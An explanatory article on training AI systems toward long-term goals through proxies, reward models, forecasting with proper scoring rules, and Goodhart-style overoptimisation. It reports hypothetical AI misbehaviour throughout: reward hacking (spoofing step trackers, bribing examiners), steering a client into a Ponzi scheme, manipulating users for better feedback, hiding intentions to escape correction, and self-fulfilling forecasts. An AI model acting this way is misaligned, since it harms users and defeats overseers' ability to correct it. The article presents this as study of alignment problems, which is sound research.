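# Training AI systems toward long-term goals with measurable proxies and judgements made in hindsight

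## What a training target is and why distant goals lack one

A training target is the quantity or judgement that a machine-learning system is trained to predict or increase. For a chess program, the target can be the goal itself. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) assign 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other, which covers everything that matters to a player who only wants to win. Few of the goals people would give an AI system can be used directly as targets. Someone saving for retirement finds out decades later whether the advice they got was good, but a system in training needs a signal long before then. Developers therefore train on something available sooner, and their choice heavily influences how the finished system behaves.

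### Policy, reward and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. It maps each state to a probability for every available action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, and after many rounds the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold.

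A heater takes time to warm a room, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. Training maximises an expected sum of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The number of steps $T$ sets the horizon, the length of time after an action over which its consequences count. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones. Nothing that happens after the horizon affects what the policy learns.

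Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward from people, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a personal question. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions, collect several of its answers to each prompt, and ask people which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a new output would get. In the usual version, it gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Finally, developers train the policy to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern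 in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy in this final stage.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modeling as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. The approach depends on an assumption the paper states explicitly, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A client who could not build a portfolio can still tell whether she has become richer. But when the outcome is ten years away, the evaluator has nothing to evaluate yet.

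RLHF for language models mostly avoids the difficulty by keeping the horizon very short. Lambert describes the standard set-up as a single step in which the model gives one answer to one prompt from a dataset and receives one score, with no discounting because there are no later rewards. Longer conversations can be modelled with a longer horizon, but the standard version does not account for what the user does the following week.

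### An AI financial adviser

An AI system that invests a client's money illustrates the trouble with horizons. The example comes from *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a 2021 piece by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which such an adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. The figures here are illustrative and not from the story. Plan A shows a gain of 8% a year for three years and then loses 60% in year four. Plan B earns 4% every year.

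| End of year | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 108.0 | 104.0 |
| 2 | 116.6 | 108.2 |
| 3 | 126.0 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 117.0 |

If the developers score the adviser on the balance at the end of year three, plan A is ahead by 13.5 and training makes the adviser more likely to choose it. If they measure a year later, plan B is ahead by 66.6, so the measurement date alone determines which plan training favours.

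Discounting can do similar damage, but only if it is extreme. If the reward is each year's change in the balance, with the first year at full weight, plan A comes out ahead over the full four years only when the discount factor is below about 0.44, which cuts the year-four loss to less than a tenth of its size. Hardly anyone discounts savings that steeply, so the horizon is what matters for the adviser. Four years is long enough to compare these two plans, but not every pair. A fund that shows 8% until it collapses in year six would still beat plan B at the end of year four.

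### Three obstacles to training on a distant goal

The most obvious problem is delay. A developer who wants four-year results has to wait four years for each of them, and by then the adviser that made the decisions is long out of date. Delay is a familiar problem outside AI too. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) notes that experiments are often short even when they inform decisions about survival, customer retention or revenue. Late results are also harder to learn from, because by year four the account balance reflects hundreds of trades and a good deal of luck. Training has to work out which actions produced the result, a difficulty known as credit assignment. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer assistants optimised for users' long-term well-being. They argue that feedback grows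 sparse and noisy as horizons lengthen, and that training then drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful.

Other results stay hidden however long the developer waits. In a fraud, the recorded account balance differs from the money actually there. Some of what the client wanted, such as fewer worries or a better grasp of her own finances, may never appear in the records of the adviser's developers. Anderson and colleagues likewise complain that chat assistant platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the problem that prompted it. Cost is part of the reason, since follow-up surveys with validated questionnaires could measure some of those effects, but no survey can reveal what the client herself never finds out.

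Two people with a complete and honest record of all four years can still disagree about what counts as success. A client who needed a house deposit at the end of year three, and withdrew 126.0 on time, did well out of plan A. If plan A was a Ponzi scheme, her gain came from other clients' savings, and whether the adviser succeeded depends on whose interests count. Anderson and colleagues treat the length of the horizon and whose welfare to count as choices made by default in current training, and they point out that philosophers and psychologists dispute what well-being is. They wrote a position paper, so it does not establish how often raters disagree in practice. Leike and colleagues leave the question of whose preferences to follow out of scope and consider one system with one user. That is a reasonable way to isolate the technical problem, but it does not provide a target for an adviser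 to a married couple, whose preferences may differ.

These obstacles need different remedies. A good early signal shortens the wait, and better instruments show more of what happened, but the couple can't use either to determine which of them is right.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When any of these obstacles prevents developers from observing a goal in time, or at all, they use a proxy, which is a training target that stands in for the goal. A reward model's score is two steps removed from the goal. It estimates what raters prefer in a controlled setting, and those preferences stand in for what later users want.

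Goodhart's law is the general warning about this practice. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. In the adviser's case, the balance looked like a good measure because it rises with wealth among ordinary funds. But training that rewards a high balance from any source also rewards funds whose balance rises without a matching rise in wealth.

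One natural proxy for a distant goal is a reward for steps along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out, using a three-state example. The system spends a long time in a common state, where the reward is 0, before reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can reach a goal state with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy keeps cycling through the three states. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of $M/20$ for each step in the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal, and matches the true reward everywhere else. If a full cycle takes 100 steps, cycling averages roughly $M/100$ per step on the proxy, while staying in the intermediate state averages $M/20$. Training on the proxy therefore produces a policy that stays in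 the intermediate state permanently, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy in the example can reach.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing between means and ends, however slight, provided $M$ is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect the same failure wherever large rewards are rare and a step toward them is easy to repeat, which describes many long-term goals fairly well.

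Reward models can pick up this confusion without anyone intending it, because people's choices already depend on forecasts. Van Roy gives the example of a buyer who chooses between two cars partly by how well each will age. A reward model that attributes the whole choice to immediate satisfaction treats a means as an end. He also describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared short stretches of play in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The policy trained on their choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

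### Four possible targets for the adviser

The account balance is the simplest candidate. It is easy to obtain every day and needs no interpretation. It also has both weaknesses already described, because the answer depends on the date and a dishonest fund can report any balance it likes.

An early indicator, which statisticians call a surrogate, is a quantity observed soon after an action and used to estimate its later effect. The first-year return is a crude one, and by that measure plan A wins by 8 to 4. The speed at which a fund pays out withdrawals might be a better indicator, if older records show that funds that are slow to pay tend to collapse. To check this, someone must have followed funds for long enough to see them fail. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on an industry workshop about digital services, states that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment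 when judging such an indicator.

The client's later verdict is a hindsight judgement, a rating she gives after seeing the consequences (or a simulation of them). It can reflect things the balance omits, such as her sleepless nights over the losses or her willingness to accept a lower return for a simpler portfolio. But like the balance, her verdict depends on when it is taken, and at the end of year three she is delighted with plan A. She can also judge only what she knows about, so she gives a good rating to a fraud she hasn't discovered.

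The last candidate is the client's verdict on a forecast, which is a foresight judgement. The adviser's developers show her what each plan should lead to, and she rates the plans before any money moves, so they don't have to wait for the outcome. She will presumably choose plan B if the forecast includes the 60% loss, and plan A if it predicts that three good years will be followed by a fourth, so the quality of her rating depends mostly on the forecast. An ordinary RLHF rating is often a foresight judgement too, but the rater isn't shown a forecast and has to make her own, as the car buyer does.

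### Predicting a target and raising it

Each of these four targets can be used in two ways. Suppose an archive records each past client's circumstances $x$, the plan $a$ she followed and her balance $y$ four years later. One use is to train a model $f$ to predict the balance by minimising the average of $(f(x,a)-y)^2$. For a client in plan A the correct output is 50.4, so an output of 126.0 incurs a large penalty, even though it is higher. The other use is to train a policy on the same data to choose the $a$ that makes $y$ as large as possible, so that training rewards higher balances.

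The difference between the predictor and the policy is clearest when the target is flawed. Suppose the archive stops at year three. The predictor now outputs 126.0 for plan A. That answer is true, but the question's horizon is too short. A careful client can still ask what happens after year three, whereas the policy puts her money into plan A before she can ask.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a safety proposal on the distinction between a system that forecasts the consequences of actions and one that makes predictions in order to influence what happens. To get the first kind, they require that training depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, so that the effects of a published prediction never feed back as reward. A forecast that a fund will fail, for example, can start a run on the fund. If developers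 kept rewarding a predictor for accuracy on events it had helped to cause, training could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions that include such predictors being rare at the outset. The proof is not a test of a working system, and they give only a list of requirements for how the training data should be prepared.

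They also acknowledge that someone can use an honest predictor as a component of an agent. For the adviser, this takes a few lines of code that query the predictor for the balance under every available plan and buy the plan with the highest predicted balance. The combined system raises the target, although no part of it was trained to do so. RLHF combines the two uses by design, training a reward model to predict ratings and a policy to raise those predictions. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly every answer its raters have compared and still steer the policy toward bad answers, because training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, including those scored highly by mistake.

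## Measurable quantities as training targets

The simplest proxy for a distant goal is a measurable quantity, meaning a number read from fixed instruments or records at a stated time, without anyone judging the result. One example is the client's account balance at the end of year four. Anyone who reads the ledger on that date gets the same figure. Her rating of the adviser on a scale from one to ten is also a number, but it does not qualify because it records a judgement. People still choose which quantity to read, with what instrument and when, but they do so before the system acts.

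The line between measurable quantities and judgements is not always clear. A machine can mark a multiple-choice exam, while an essay needs an examiner, but both results are stored as scores in the same database. Whether an event happened can also be a measurable quantity, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, if records show the answer. For example, records can show whether a fund suspended withdrawals before June, but whether it treated its clients fairly is a matter of judgement.

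### Rewarding the number or forecasting it

Developers can use a measured quantity directly as the reward. They choose how and when to measure it, let the policy act, wait for the measurement, train the policy on the result and repeat. This works well when the result comes quickly, as a game score does, or when a simulator can replace the wait. If the target is a balance measured after four years and there is no simulator, ten rounds of training take forty years. Because the reward depends only on the measurement, the method can find strategies that no person has thought of, but it also gives full reward to measurement tampering, which makes the records look good without improving the situation they are meant to reflect.

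Training an outcome predictor $f$ on an archive of past clients lets developers use waiting that has already happened. For a new client in circumstances $x$, the system then picks the plan $a$ with the highest forecast:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a} f(x,a)$$

The rule for choosing a plan is separate from the predictor, so developers can change the rule without retraining anything. If the predictor also outputs probabilities, developers could reject every plan with more than a 5% chance of losing half the client's money.

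An archive covers only plans that somebody followed. Clients who chose risky plans may also have differed from the rest in ways the records omit, so a forecast for a new client can be wrong even when the model fits the archive well. Choosing the plan with the highest forecast makes the error worse. If 100 plans would all end at 110, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the highest forecast will average about 122.5, because this choice tends to select the plan with the largest overestimate.

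### Rewards from real-world signals

In their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for rewarding measured quantities directly. They predict that future agents will learn mostly by acting in the world and observing the results. Their passage on rewards lists dozens of candidate signals, including cost, exam results, income, energy consumption and likes, which are a tally of small human judgements. Byrnes (2025) quotes this passage at length before criticising it in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Silver and Sutton suggest that maximising even one of these signals very effectively might require broad intelligence, since a simple goal in a complex world can take many skills to achieve. But they accept that an agent maximising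 only one fixed signal would not do whatever its user wanted.

So they let the user's goal determine the reward. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with its environment, and outputs a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For one who wants to learn Spanish, it might return her exam results. In a simple version, the reward at time $t$ is a weighted sum

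$$r_t=\sum_i w_i\,s_{i,t}$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the reading of signal $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and her reports adjust the weights. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the goal at the top and measured signals at the bottom. They hope that a small amount of human data could in this way steer a large amount of learning.

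Byrnes also quotes a podcast in which Silver applied the idea to the thought experiment of a system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and covers the world with them. Silver suggested that if the system's overall goal were human well-being and it observed people's distress, it would change its mix of signals once the paperclips began to upset them. He added that an enormous amount of research remained.

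### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will learn from experience but thinks this reward scheme would make it dangerous, partly because an agent could raise any of the signals in ways the user didn't want. An agent rewarded for the step count on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for an exam result five years away could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe whoever runs the exam. Byrnes grants that a short horizon might reduce the danger, but an agent whose only goal is the next hour's fitness can't make long-term plans, which were a large part of the proposal's appeal.

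Byrnes also worries about what an agent learns from its reward. In the kind of reinforcement learning he has in mind, the agent compares plans using a learned estimate of future reward and receives the real reward only after carrying out a plan. The estimate can be badly wrong for plans unlike any the agent has tried. At present, developers who see bad behaviour change the reward and train again. Byrnes argues that this stops working once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide its intentions.

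The user-feedback layer would catch some of these errors. If the tracker on the paint shaker records 40,000 steps for a user on a day she spent in bed, she can report that she is unhappy, and the layer lowers the weight on steps. This works only if she notices the problem, reports it before any irreversible damage occurs, and would be better served by some other mix of signals. Byrnes denies that any other mix would serve her better. He pictures the layer as a small learning system that sets coefficients on perhaps 100 signals. If every setting leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, he argues, a more sophisticated method of choosing among them doesn't help.

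He concedes that he may have misread a vague passage. He also supports the claim about every setting with examples rather than a proof, and many of the examples require an agent that can coerce or outwit people. Many mixes would presumably work well enough for weaker agents.

The user's feedback poses a harder problem for the proposal. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one can view this feedback as the agent's overall objective, which would make the final target a human verdict rather than a measured quantity. Byrnes replies that the agent could then gain by forcing the user to give better reports, or by altering her so that she does. The financial adviser can fail under this scheme even without manipulation. At the end of year three, plan A's client is delighted, so her feedback raises the weight on the account balance just before the 60% loss.

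In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking (earning reward in ways nobody intended) before agents can become extremely capable, so the tools would exist by the time they were needed. Byrnes replied that he expected ordinary debugging to keep fixing flagrant cheating in language models, but that his argument concerned later systems that rely far more on reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought that patches could work in every case developers test and still fail in extreme ones. Neither side offers an experiment. But Silver and Sutton give only a sketch, and Byrnes has good grounds to object that it contains no reward function shown to be safe for a very capable agent to maximise.

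### Proper scoring rules

Outcome predictors avoid part of this dispute, because training rewards them for being right about a number whether it turns out high or low. Most experiments use yes-or-no events. The model outputs a probability $p$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the penalty $(p-y)^2$. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the expected penalty is

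$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$. A forecaster therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her best estimate of the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

When the true chance is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 has an expected penalty of $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. Forecasting 0.9 has an expected penalty of $0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.81=0.25$, the same as always answering 0.5. Not all plausible rules have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, the honest forecast of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so training would push the model toward false certainty. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper too, but its penalty for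 a confident mistake has no upper limit.

The guarantee holds only on average. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of rolling a six. The right forecast is 1/6, but when the roll comes up six, a forecast of 1 earns the highest reward. Similarly, if the true chance of an event is 0.7, a model that answers 0.9 scores better than one that answers 0.7 seven times in ten. Its average score is still worse because it loses more in the other three cases than it gains in those seven. Training needs many events to distinguish that difference from luck.

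### Language models trained on resolved events

Prediction markets, where people bet on public events, supply thousands of questions with known answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used 10,000 questions from Polymarket and later added about 100,000 program-generated questions. For each market question, they picked a random date before it closed and gave a language model with 14 billion parameters the news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score of the model's probability estimate, and an answer with no readable probability got −1, the worst possible reward. They trained the model on each question only once, because a second pass would have taught it the answers.

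They then tested it on 1,265 questions from after the training period. Combining seven forecasts per question, the trained model had an average penalty of 0.190, against 0.215 for the model they started from and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's prices did better, with a penalty of 0.151. Training also improved calibration. The average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

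The training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper score. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and rewards each one by its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. When Turtel and colleagues kept that division, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, the share dropped to 7.9%, but the model also began to produce gibberish and switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence. Penalizing such text reduced the problem.

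Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out why the division does harm. For an outcome $k$ with true chance $q_k$, training no longer aims at $q_k$ but at a value proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of scores that the model's answers would get if $k$ happened. Take a true chance of 0.7 and answers clustered near 0.7. Under the Brier score the spread is proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and to 0.7 if it doesn't, so training aims at

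$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.7/0.3+0.3/0.7}\approx0.845$$

Once the answers reach 0.845, the same calculation gives about 0.93, and the forecasts keep drifting toward certainty. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can take other forms, but in Ye and colleagues' runs it again appeared as overconfidence.

Their main change was to have the model search for evidence during training. The 2025 model could read only the headlines it was given, whereas theirs chooses its own searches of an archive that returns nothing published after the forecast date. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them forecast at several dates. On 230 later events the penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626, which is nearly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.624, but still behind the market. Many of these questions have more than two options and the penalty adds up over all of them, so spreading the probability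 evenly scores 0.771.

To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave the same forecasting models articles found by the original model and articles found by the trained one. The trained model's articles lowered the penalty by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models used the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Training on several dates for each event, instead of one, helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

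The best 2026 result against frontier models came from the forecasting company Mantic. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Jeen and Aitchison, 2026) describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, using a reward based on the Brier score and supplying research gathered in advance. The model was tested on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and scored on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro and the other frontier models in the comparison. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

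A model can beat other language models and still forecast poorly. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained model finished ahead of four frontier models, with a penalty of 0.254 against 0.256 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than all five. The questions were hard, because the test excluded any that the market had priced below 10% or above 90%, but the market still scored 0.189. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tested 12 models on replayed market questions and also found that all of them did worse than the market. Training on resolved events does improve a model's forecasts, often by a good margin, but it has not yet produced a model that forecasts better than a prediction market.

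### From forecasts to decisions

Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting on the model's forecasts. They bought one share whenever the model's probability was above the market price and bet against the event whenever it was below, with a cent added for costs. The bets cost \$433 and made a profit of \$52, compared with \$39 for o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market had priced between 40% and 60%. The researchers had not trained the model to make money. They added the betting rule after training, which makes this a small working example of an outcome predictor guiding actions.

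This case is unusually easy, partly because profit was the whole goal and the researchers had chosen it beforehand. An AI adviser could perfectly forecast its client's bank balance and how many sleepless nights she would have, and still have no way to work out how much money she would give up for fewer sleepless nights. Training it on more events whose outcomes are known wouldn't help, because the outcomes show only what happened, not what she should have wanted.

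Betting also requires only one forecast per question, because a one-share bet hardly affects whether the event happens. The adviser needs to forecast what would follow from plan A and from plan B, though only one of those outcomes will ever be observed. Questions like "Will this happen by June?" don't test forecasts of alternative plans, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can compare actions.

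The horizons are also short. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used questions that resolved within days to several weeks, and Afifi and colleagues went up to 90 days. *OpenForecaster*, a post about a related training project, explains that waiting for real future events is too slow, so developers use events that took place after the model's training data ended. The model can't have read the answers. But to train on public events four years out, developers would need a model that knew nothing of the past four years. A client's account is private, so a current model wouldn't have seen its results, though it would still know how the markets had done.

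*OpenForecaster* could check the model's forecasts about 2025 to 2028 only for consistency with one another, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong. On one measure, training reduced contradictions by 15% overall but increased those between the forecast for an event and the forecast for its opposite by 46%.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Proper scoring rewards honesty on the assumption that a forecast doesn't change the true chance of the event. Ye and colleagues build this assumption into their definition, which compares possible forecasts against one fixed distribution of outcomes. *Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as "independent of the model." The assumption is safe for archived events, since a new forecast can't alter last year's election, but much less safe for an adviser whose forecasts are read by thousands of investors.

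Consider a fund that has a 10% chance of failing if its clients stay calm. If the adviser publishes a forecast of failure above 50%, they rush to withdraw and the chance rises to 99%. A forecast of 10% is accurate and has an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecast of 99% is accurate too, because it brings about the failure, and its expected penalty is only 0.0099. Training on the Brier score would favour the forecast that ruins the fund. Once the true chance depends on the forecast, the expected penalty becomes

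$$(p-q(p))^2+q(p)(1-q(p))$$

and the last term is no longer out of the forecaster's hands. A predictor can lower it by making events more certain.

When a forecast influences the outcome, the accurate forecast can even have the worst expected score. Suppose the chance of failure rises linearly with the adviser's published forecast $p$, from 20% at $p=0$ to 80% at $p=1$. The chance of failure is then $q(p)=0.2+0.6p$, and the only accurate forecast is 0.5. Its expected penalty is 0.25, the highest of any forecast, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 0 or 1.

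Training can reward a model for influencing the outcomes it forecasts only if the reward covers events that happened after people had seen the forecasts. *Future-as-Label* trained entirely on past events and did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a live stream of unresolved questions, so its forecasts could in principle influence outcomes if people acted on them. Bengio and colleagues require that training use only a fixed dataset, which would remove the reward for influence, but investors could still react to the finished predictor's published forecasts. Developers who want to keep learning from new events could score only forecasts that they had kept secret until the outcome was known, but they would then get no feedback on the forecasts that clients used.

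## What happens to a measure when a system is trained to raise it

Even if reported balances track wealth across ordinary funds, they are weak evidence of the wealth of the one fund in a thousand that reports the highest balance. Training favours that fund, and how badly the proxy misleads in its case depends on why the proxy differs from the goal.

Random error does the mildest damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy score that equals the true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, with variances $V_X$ for the true value and $V_Z$ for the noise, an option that scores $\hat{x}$ has an expected true value of

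$$\hat{x}\,\frac{V_X}{V_X+V_Z}$$

Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 10 and errors have a standard deviation of 5. An option that scores 20 is then worth 16 on average, and one that scores 30 is worth 24. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better option on average. When Gao and colleagues optimised a proxy, the true score rose for a while and then fell. Noise of this kind can't explain the fall. Either the errors behave differently at extreme scores, or the proxy leaves out something that the policy can sacrifice for a higher score.

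### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) isolate the effect of omission by using a model with no measurement error. A state of the world $s$ consists of $L$ attributes, and people prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where the cost function $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. People's utility $U$ depends on all $L$ attributes, but the proxy depends on only $J<L$ of them. A robot changes the state gradually and, in the long run, raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

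The example is a system that recommends content and affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. The table adds illustrative figures, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system gives up diversity and well-being at the same rate.

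| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute its sensitivity, which in this example is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, moving a unit from diversity to revenue raises utility, because it adds 1/6 and subtracts only 1/12. Once all four attributes reach 5, further trades lower utility, but the proxy still includes only the gains in revenue and engagement.

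They prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy and score higher. The lower bound might still be tolerable.

In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This happens if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach it and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. A compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Put loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or makes the world bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for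 this to hold.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth says he thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It doesn't guarantee harm when the lower bounds are mild. If the recommender had started with 3 on every attribute, utility would have been 12, and the final 14.1 would have been an improvement. The condition also excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimising a proxy can hurt people even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

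His replacement, which he calls Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the starting point. It requires that some omitted attribute is now above its lower bound, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present one. When both hold, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The recommender in the table meets the condition, because its utility started at 18 and no state without diversity has a utility above 17.3. Actual Balance uses only the ranking of states, so nobody has to put a number on how good each one is.

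When numbers are available, Neth also measures the loss. The final state is 3.9 worse than the starting state and 5.9 worse than the best possible state. If measuring everything that matters loses less than 5.9, it is better than using the proxy. All these results describe where optimisation ends but not how soon it gets there, and a system that stops partway may do only good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. If the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase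 in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

Neth objects that both remedies depend on measuring the attributes that people left out because they couldn't measure them. He prefers a more modest rule of optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires people to know only whether things are improving, but even that is hard to tell when the goal is distant. The financial adviser's client would see plan A improving her life for three years and would stop only after the 60% loss.

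In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give conditions under which virtually any objective that evaluates outcomes rather than actions, including one learned from data, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, much as the recommender was at its best partway through.

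### Overoptimised reward models

Before 2022, researchers had often seen reward models fail under heavy optimisation, but measuring this carefully with human ratings was too expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimised for the proxy score.

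They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a policy produces $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The alternative was ordinary reinforcement learning. To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its output probabilities move away from those of the starting policy. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

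$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, but the coefficients' values differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the score peaks at about 1,400 answers, and the gain disappears only at around 200 billion, assuming the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then successfully tested its predictions at $n=60{,}000$.

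Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model. Penalising this divergence, as is usual in RLHF, had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

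*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula's exact shape.

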